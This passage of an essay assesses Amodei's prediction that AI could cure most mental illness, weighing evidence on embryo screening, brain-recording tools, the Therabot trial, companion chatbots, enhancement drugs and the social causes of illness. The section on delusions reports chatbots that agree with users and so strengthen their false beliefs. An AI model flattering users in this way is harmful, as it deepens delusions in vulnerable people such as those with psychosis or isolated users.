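| Schizophrenia, best score from common variants (24%) | 1% | 0.24% | 76% | 0.76 percentage points |
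| Depression, present score (5.8%) | 15% | 10.7% | 29% | 4.3 percentage points |

A company could truthfully advertise that embryo screening halves the risk of schizophrenia, but about 200 couples would have to use it to prevent one case. Couples with a family history of the illness would benefit more. The figures somewhat overstate the benefit because they were calculated as if all five embryos could lead to a birth and the score predicted differences in risk as accurately between siblings as between strangers. Current scores are much less accurate for people without European ancestry.

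The 76% in the table shows that Amodei's "most" is achievable in principle for schizophrenia. But almost every couple would have to conceive through IVF, and fewer than 3% of American babies are conceived that way.

Even universal embryo screening would come too late for the forecast. Schizophrenia usually begins between the late teens and the early thirties. A child conceived in December 2026 will turn 20 in 2047, but Amodei's 5 to 10 years end in 2038 even if powerful AI arrives as late as 2028. Screening also can't help anyone already born. He could reply that he only predicted that prevention would become possible, not that the benefits would be visible by then. He makes this point about longevity, noting that scientists might double the human lifespan within the period without yet knowing that they had. But embryo screening can't help meet the deadline in the roadshow statement.

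Amodei also writes that recent studies suggest the links between psychiatric risk and desirable traits may have been overstated. He is partly right. *Cross-trait assortative mating is widespread and inflates genetic correlation estimates* (Border and colleagues, 2022) showed that such links can appear simply because people with one trait tend to have children with people who have another. The link to creativity, the best-known supposed benefit, is also small. Power and colleagues (2015) found that polygenic scores for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder were higher in Icelandic artists but explained less than 1% of the differences in creativity.

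Variants that raise the risk of schizophrenia are associated with slightly lower intelligence test scores, so parents who select against them would probably do little to reduce their children's intelligence. The risk he describes is more realistic for anorexia and autism, because variants that raise the risk of either are associated with staying longer in education.

### Reading and altering brain circuits

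The tools Amodei has in mind for treating existing patients measure many individual neurons and change what they do. He names three:

- **Optogenetics** uses a virus to carry the gene for a light-sensitive protein into neurons, which researchers then control with a laser or lamp. Stanford Engineering's *The future of neuroscience* credits the psychiatrist Karl Deisseroth with developing it. In people, doctors have tested it mainly in the eye, where it partly restored a blind man's sight in 2021.
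- **Neural probes** are thin needles covered in electrodes that pick up the electrical signals of nearby neurons. They already work in people. Paulk and colleagues (2022) recorded more than 200 neurons at once in patients who were undergoing brain surgery for other reasons. A human brain has about 86 billion.
- **Molecular ticker tapes** would have each neuron write a record of its own activity. In one version, which Linghu and colleagues (2023) tested in mice, cells build a protein chain that grows over time and carries coloured marks showing when certain genes were active. Researchers have to remove the tissue and put it under a microscope to read the chain, which rules out using it in living patients.

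The tools that work best in mice are therefore mostly unavailable for psychiatric patients. Amodei lists better implanted devices among the inventions AI might bring, and AI could also help design safer viruses for carrying genes into neurons. But surgeons would still have to implant many of these devices in patients' heads, and few people with moderate depression are likely to agree to that.

Some of the best results so far come from magnetic pulses sent through the scalp, a much cruder tool that needs no surgery. In *Stanford Neuromodulation Therapy (SNT)*, Cole and colleagues (2022) tested this on 29 people whose depression had resisted other treatments. They used a brain scan to choose each patient's target and gave ten short sessions a day for five days. Fourteen patients received real pulses and 15 a convincing imitation. Four weeks later, depression scores had fallen by 52.5% in the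 treated group and 11.1% in the imitation group. At some point in those four weeks, 79% of the treated patients had almost no symptoms, compared with 13% of the others.

Amodei thinks large effects like this would make trials quick, and the researchers did stop recruiting early because the results were so clear. But the trial was very small, and four weeks is too short to show recovery in a condition that often returns.

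An earlier trial of a more invasive treatment is a reason for caution. Holtzheimer and colleagues (2017) implanted electrodes deep in the brains of 90 people with severe depression, a method that had looked impressive in small studies without a control group. After six months, 20% of those with the current on had responded, compared with 17% of those with it off.

Ed Boyden helped develop optogenetics and the protein-chain recorder. In Conversations with Tyler's *Ed Boyden on Minding your Brain (Ep. 64)*, recorded before Amodei's essay, he said that basically no brain diseases, such as Alzheimer's or epilepsy, could be cured. He added that researchers lacked the detailed theories needed to build predictive models of how people form emotions or make decisions. If he is right, better tools will produce a lot of data that nobody yet knows how to interpret.

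### Artificial networks as models of the brain

Amodei hopes that interpretability can help supply the missing theories, because he thinks brains and artificial networks raise the same basic question of how large numbers of simple units, shaped by training, work together to compute something useful. His one example is the mechanism that researchers found first in AI systems and later in mice.

He is almost certainly referring to high-low frequency detectors. *High-Low Frequency Detectors (2021)* describes 15 artificial neurons, in a network trained to recognize images, that respond to a boundary with fine detail on one side and a smooth or blurry area on the other. The network uses them to detect where one object ends and another begins. Christopher Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic with Amodei and others, first noticed them. The researchers found similar neurons in several other networks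 and suggested that natural vision might use them too.

Two years later, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2023) reported something similar in mice in *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*. In the published version, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026), they describe showing mice 5,100 photographs while recording thousands of neurons, then training an artificial network overnight to predict each neuron's response. They used the network to generate images that should excite a particular neuron and showed these to the same mice the next day. Many neurons had a receptive field, the patch of the scene a neuron responds to, in two parts, one preferring a fixed, coarse pattern and the other a finer texture that could shift about. The researchers write that this "closely parallels" the artificial detectors.

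The match is striking, and the artificial copy of the mouse's visual system also let the researchers test far more images than they could show a mouse. But early vision is among the best-understood parts of the brain, and image-recognition networks borrowed their basic design from it. There is no comparable match for mood or delusions. Amodei also suspects that the details of how individual neurons communicate will not matter for most of the interesting questions. That may be true for vision, but nearly all psychiatric drugs act on those details, which a network without dopamine or acetylcholine leaves out.

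His other suggestion is that neuroscientists should pay more attention to what the brain optimizes and how it is built, and less to the detailed computations that result. He bases this on scaling in AI, where developers learned that a simple objective, such as predicting the next word, can produce very complex behaviour if the network and its training data are large enough. He has a "vague sense" that neuroscientists haven't fully absorbed this lesson.

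In *A deep learning framework for neuroscience* (2019), Blake Richards and colleagues urged neuroscientists to study the brain's objectives, learning rules and architecture, years before Amodei recommended something similar. Other researchers doubt that larger AI models are good guides to the brain. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025), Linsley, Feng and Serre found that image-recognition networks used to become more like primate vision as they improved, but that the resemblance has since levelled off and in some cases declined.

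Amodei's two suggestions are also in some tension, because interpretability is largely the study of the detailed computations that he considers less interesting. Psychiatrists would probably need both kinds of knowledge, since knowing what brains optimize might explain why people can become depressed, but treating a patient means finding out what has gone wrong in that patient's brain.

In 2026 Wekenborg and colleagues proposed using AI more directly, by inducing something like a mental disorder in a language model and testing treatments on it before people. Researchers could give each treatment to an identical copy of the model, which is impossible with patients. If this worked, it would ease the shortage of human evidence seen with ulotaront.

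Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, explain why it is hard to know whether an AI agent is a good model of mental illness. In an earlier experiment, GPT-4 scored as highly anxious on a questionnaire after reading about a traumatic event, and less so after reading a relaxation exercise. But its training text contains many descriptions of how people react to trauma and relaxation, so it could have given the expected answers without anything in it resembling anxiety. A rat that stops trying to escape electric shocks is better evidence in this respect, because it can't have learned the behavior from descriptions of depression.

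Schulz and Scheuber examined 43 studies that described machines in psychiatric terms or induced comparable states in them. None ruled out that the machine was extrapolating from its training text. Three tested a psychiatric theory against its rivals, but their results were inconclusive. They think better evidence could come from experiments on a model's internal workings, or from states caused by what happens to a machine rather than by text describing them. Until then, they recommend treating a trial run on a model as its forecast of how patients would respond. A good forecast could still save time by helping researchers choose which treatments to test first, and they could check its accuracy against trials whose results the model had not been exposed to.

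## AI coaching, everyday experience and what can be cured

Amodei's fourth route to a cure is psychological treatment. He expects AI to help develop new therapies and help patients keep to existing ones. He also imagines an "AI coach" that studies how a person deals with others and helps them become more effective. Researchers can already test this route on large numbers of people, because the software exists and testing it requires neither surgery nor years of laboratory work. If each test took two months, a team could run 60 in a decade, each building on the last, but it would still take years to show that patients stay well.

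Nicholas Jacobson, one of the researchers behind the chatbot Therabot, says in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) that the United States has one available provider for every 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety. A therapist who held 25 sessions a week and gave each patient 12 sessions would treat about 100 people a year, so treating all 1,600 would take about 16 years. A chatbot only as good as an ordinary therapist could therefore help many people who now get no therapy.

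### Therapy from a chatbot

Therabot's developers trained it on dialogues based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. For *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues recruited 210 adults with depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned about half to use Therabot for eight weeks, with daily reminders for the first four, and put the rest on a waiting list.

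Depressive symptoms fell by an average of 51% among Therabot's users, anxiety by 31% and concerns related to eating disorders by 19%, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). These figures include improvement that would have happened anyway. On a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, users' scores fell by 7.9 points in eight weeks, while the scores of people on the waiting list fell by 4.2, so Therabot accounted for slightly less than half of the drop in its users' scores.

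Because participants were assigned to groups at random, the trial shows that access to Therabot caused the extra improvement. It can't show that the therapy itself was responsible, since people on the waiting list received no daily attention and knew they weren't getting Therabot. Heinz and colleagues recommend comparing Therabot with another active treatment next. The engagement results were encouraging for Amodei's hope that AI will help patients keep to their treatment. On average, users opened Therabot on 24 days and spent about six hours on it in total. They rated their bond with it about as highly as outpatients rate their bond with a human therapist.

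Later results have been mixed. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review that found modest reductions in depressive symptoms, but in trials too weak to show whether the AI caused them. *Can AI-Powered Mental Health Apps Improve Well-Being* (Zijtregtop) reports lasting gains in wellbeing from an app in Mexico, but *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* (Shroff, 2026) reports that a chatbot did not help women around the time of childbirth. According to *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026), psychologists who scored a chatbot's sessions on a scale for human therapists found it very empathetic but poor at adapting its techniques to the individual. Current models may already be better at adapting.

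Therabot used techniques that human therapists had developed, so the trial provides little evidence about whether AI can invent better ones. *Are psychotherapies for young people growing stronger?* (Weisz et al., 2019) examined 453 trials from five decades and found that treatments for anxiety had become no more effective and treatments for depression had become less effective. AI would therefore have to start a trend of improvement rather than speed up an existing one.

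### Delusions, lawsuits and loneliness

Staff supervised Therabot closely, intervening 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and correcting the chatbot 13 times for inappropriate responses such as giving medical advice. Many people who seek comfort from AI have no such protection. Vinh, Goodman and Sherrill point out in *Psychiatry’s Blind Spot* that these people turn to general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, which were not designed as therapists.

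One danger is that a chatbot will strengthen a delusion. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop in *Technological folie à deux* (2025). A user mentions a strange suspicion, and the chatbot, which tends to agree with people, treats it as reasonable. The user becomes more confident and adds details, and the chatbot, adapting to the conversation so far, goes along with those too. People with psychosis are especially vulnerable because they already struggle to check their beliefs against reality. Isolated people may have nobody to contradict the chatbot.

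Case reports suggest that this happens, but they can't show how often chatbots cause delusions in people who would otherwise have stayed well. In Harvard Medicine, the psychiatrist John Torous notes that public discussion has mostly ignored whether the people affected were already predisposed to mental illness. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With about 800 million users at the time, that was roughly 560,000 people, but many of them would have been ill even without ChatGPT. Torous was also on a team that reviewed 119 papers in August 2026 and listed 22 kinds of harm from chatbots. According to SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026), the team concluded that nobody yet knows how often hallucination, bias or excessive agreement occurs, or how much it affects users.

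The lawsuits against Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to AI characters, are also weak evidence about whether chatbots cause harm. Megan Garcia sued the company in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son killed himself following months of intense conversations with one of its chatbots, and other families brought similar cases. In January 2026 the company and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle several of them, including Garcia's, so no court ruled on whether the chatbot had caused her son's death. The cases show that vulnerable teenagers were using these products heavily, which is reason enough to want safeguards.

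Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 and found that a third had used AI as a companion, and that those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness (Gault, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, November 2026). AI may have made them lonelier, but lonely people also have more reason to look for an artificial friend.

Experiments can separate these explanations. De Freitas and colleagues found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025) that chatting with an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, at least in the short term. That is evidence against the claim in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* that "a loneliness crisis in humans cannot be addressed by nonhumans". But these conversations could still leave people with fewer friends a year later.

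Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, looked more closely at this longer-term downside. They randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or 14 days. The 14-day group became slightly less lonely, met more people in person and spent more time socializing. They were still less lonely two weeks after they went back to AI.

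This experiment shows causation, but 84% of participants used AI mostly for productivity, so it was not a test of artificial friends. Many said that without AI they had asked other people for help. Amodei's AI coach could also lead people to ask each other for help less often. In Every's *How AI Can Help Fix Our Brains*, an interview with the psychiatrist Awais Aftab, the host Dan Shipper says he records his meetings and asks ChatGPT how to handle problems with colleagues. The advice may well be good, but he might otherwise have had some of those conversations with a friend.

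### Better than well

Amodei also wants people who are not ill to have more cognitive freedom, or control over their mood, attention and experience. He compares this to "biological freedom", his term for control over one's weight, appearance and reproduction. He names caffeine, modafinil and Ritalin as examples of drugs that already improve alertness or focus.

Modafinil and Ritalin have small measured effects in healthy people. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts et al., 2020) combined trials that tested people soon after a dose, and found an effect size of 0.12 for modafinil and 0.21 for methylphenidate, the drug in Ritalin. At 0.12, a randomly chosen person on modafinil would outperform a randomly chosen person on placebo about 53% of the time. Modafinil works much better in people who are short of sleep, so Amodei's optimism about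 drowsiness is better supported than his optimism about focus.

Feeling more focused is also different from thinking better. Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, gave 40 healthy people modafinil, methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine or a placebo before difficult packing puzzles. On the drugs they worked harder but found worse solutions on average. Amodei could reply that researchers developed these drugs to treat illness, and that AI might find better ones by searching for enhancers directly.

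The evidence is more dramatic for the moments of insight and peace that Amodei hopes will become more common. Griffiths and colleagues (2006) gave psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, to 36 volunteers who had never taken a hallucinogen. Two months later, two-thirds ranked the session among the five most meaningful experiences of their lives. However, nearly a third had felt strong fear during it, and all the volunteers already took part in religious or spiritual activities, which may have shaped their experiences. The study supports Amodei's view that people could have such experiences more often than they do, but it can't show whether the experiences would still feel extraordinary if people had them every week.

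Critics of enhancement worry that people would not remain free to refuse it. If most lawyers at a firm took a drug that let them work longer, a colleague who refused might miss out on promotion. Greely and colleagues (2008), who defended cognitive enhancement in *Towards responsible use of cognitive-enhancing drugs by the healthy*, acknowledged this danger and wanted laws against employers forcing drugs on staff. Such laws would do little about competition between colleagues. Amodei also opposes coercion, but he fears that people who opt out of AI's benefits could become a "dystopian underclass". If he is right about that, the pressure to accept enhancement would be severe even without coercion.

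Another objection is that a person whose good mood comes from a drug is no longer quite themselves. In *Listening to Prozac* (1993), the psychiatrist Peter Kramer described a patient who felt the opposite. After she had recovered and stopped taking Prozac, she complained that she was not herself. The philosopher David DeGrazia has argued that a change is authentic if it fits the person's own values and plans. His test works well when an adult chooses a treatment and can stop it, but less well when the treatment changes the values themselves or when parents choose it for a child.

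Critics also fear that doctors and companies will treat ordinary traits as defects. The American Psychiatric Association did this with homosexuality, which it classed as a mental disorder until 1973. Amodei encourages this worry when he describes everyday problems as "much milder versions" of severe disorders. Defenders answer that people can want to change a trait without considering it a disease, as when someone takes lessons to overcome shyness. That seems right, but companies would sell more enhancements if they persuaded shy people that something was wrong with them.

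### Broken parts and dysfunctional patterns

The word "cure" suggests that each mental illness has a hidden cause, like the bacterium behind general paresis. Aftab (2026), in *Dissolving Psychiatry's "Syphilis Problem"*, argues that most have no such cause. Over about 150 years, he writes, very few major psychiatric syndromes have turned out to be bodily diseases, and most of these discoveries date from the early 20th century. His examples include general paresis and pellagra, which comes from a vitamin deficiency.

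Aftab accepts that bodily diseases sometimes cause psychiatric symptoms. *How the body's own immune system can attack the brain* (Michelman, 2026) describes rare cases in which antibodies do this by targeting brain cells. Aftab compares such cases to the minority of high blood pressure cases caused by a kidney or hormone disorder. Most high blood pressure has no single cause, and doctors don't assume there is an undiscovered one. Aftab thinks most mental disorders are likewise "dysfunctional patterns" rather than "broken parts".

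In panic disorder, for example, a person notices their heart racing, takes it for a heart attack and becomes frightened, which makes their heart race faster. Every part of the body may be working normally, yet the pattern is disabling. Therapy can break it by teaching the person that the sensation is harmless, and many patients stay well afterwards. Aftab's argument therefore allows for recovery, but it makes a single decisive discovery for each illness less likely. It is also compatible with Amodei's suggestion that something may have gone wrong with the neural network "at a high level".

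### Poverty, trauma and isolation

Other critics think Amodei is looking in the wrong place for the causes of mental illness. In a 2023 Daedalus article, Helena Hansen and colleagues call America's mental health problem a "sociogenic crisis", meaning one that society has produced. If poverty, trauma and isolation make people ill, better drugs would treat those people, but the same conditions would keep making others ill.

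Much of the evidence shows only association. Kessler and colleagues (2010) surveyed adults in 21 countries and estimated that childhood adversities, such as abuse or the death of a parent, accounted for about 30% of mental disorders. The estimate depends on adults' memories and assumes that the adversities caused the disorders. *Nearly half of young adults report loneliness in eight-country study* (Parker, 2026) describes strong links between isolation and both depression and anxiety, but depression also makes people withdraw. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026) describes an international study in which safety at home, family finances and supportive relationships were more closely linked to young people's wellbeing than their online habits.

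Experiments that give people money provide better evidence of cause. McGuire and colleagues (2022) combined studies, many of them randomized, of cash payments covering more than 100,000 people in poorer countries. The payments improved wellbeing and mental health, with an effect size of about 0.10. Poverty contributes to mental illness, but modest sums of money reduce it only slightly.

Amodei addresses poverty in a separate part of his essay, where he describes a "dream scenario" in which AI helps poor countries' economies grow by 20% a year. He also suspects that better mental health would ease social and economic problems, so the influence would run in both directions. But he is less confident that AI can reduce inequality than that it can invent new technologies. If social conditions cause a large share of mental illness, preventing that share depends on the economic improvements he is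 less confident AI can bring.

### Autism and the neurodiversity objection

Amodei lists "low-functioning autism" among the problems that give people a very low quality of life. Supporters of neurodiversity regard autism as a natural human variation, and attribute much of the difficulty autistic people face to living in a world designed for people who aren't autistic. In *Don't Mourn for Us* (1993), the autistic activist Jim Sinclair argued that autism is inseparable from the person, so parents who wish their child were not autistic are wishing for a different child. On this view, a cure would replace people instead of helping them. Many autistic people also dislike the label "low-functioning", because it can hide what the people it describes are able to do and the help that other autistic people need.

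Amodei limits his claim to the most disabled group. According to Hughes and colleagues (2023), about 27% of autistic eight-year-olds in the US areas they studied had profound autism, meaning they spoke little or not at all, or had an IQ below 50. Some of these children injure themselves or have frequent seizures, and many will need constant care as adults. Sinclair's objection is much weaker against a treatment for seizures or self-injury than against one meant to make a child stop being autistic. It is strongest against embryo screening, which prevents an autistic person from being born and relieves nobody's suffering.

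### Treatment without a theory

Doctors can relieve severe suffering without first settling what an illness is. A drug can help someone who hears tormenting voices whether schizophrenia is one disease, several or none. *Good Mental Health Care* describes psychiatric treatment as "still fundamentally empirical", because clinicians do not know exactly how their treatments work or why they help some people and not others. Lithium calms mania, for example, but researchers still disagree about how. *The Ground Beneath the Clinic*, an essay in Aftab's newsletter, argues that the scope of medicine is "pragmatic and institutional".

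This answer is convincing for severe illness but less useful for mild anxiety or grief. In those cases, who counts as ill depends on the definition of mental illness, and so does the number of people AI would have to cure to fulfill Amodei's prediction of curing "most" of it.

AI might also improve treatment without a theory by predicting which treatments will work for which people. In his conversation with Aftab, Shipper proposes training a large model on medical records, biological data and chat logs to predict, for example, whether a particular person would benefit from the antidepressant sertraline. Aftab is hopeful but cautious. He says some models for predicting suicide were more than 90% accurate on the data their developers used, but did much worse on other groups of people.

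In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, Chekroud and colleagues (2024) reported the same weakness. Their models predicted how patients with schizophrenia would respond to antipsychotics in one trial, but did no better than chance in other trials. Shipper replies that early language models also generalized badly until developers gave them far more data and computing power. Aftab thinks Shipper is probably right that psychiatry has not yet taken full advantage of these methods, but nobody has yet assembled a psychiatric dataset nearly as large as the text used to train language models.

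Aftab has a simpler proposal. He wants AI to conduct the diagnostic interview, because it could ask detailed questions about symptoms when a doctor has only ten minutes. He often sees patients treated by other clinicians for depression or anxiety who turn out to have obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). Shipper's OCD went unrecognized for ten years, and he says the right treatment changed his life. OCD responds to a particular form of therapy and often needs different doses of medication, so a correct diagnosis can make existing treatments work much better. An AI interviewer would require no new scientific discovery, and clinics could start using one as soon as trials showed it was accurate.
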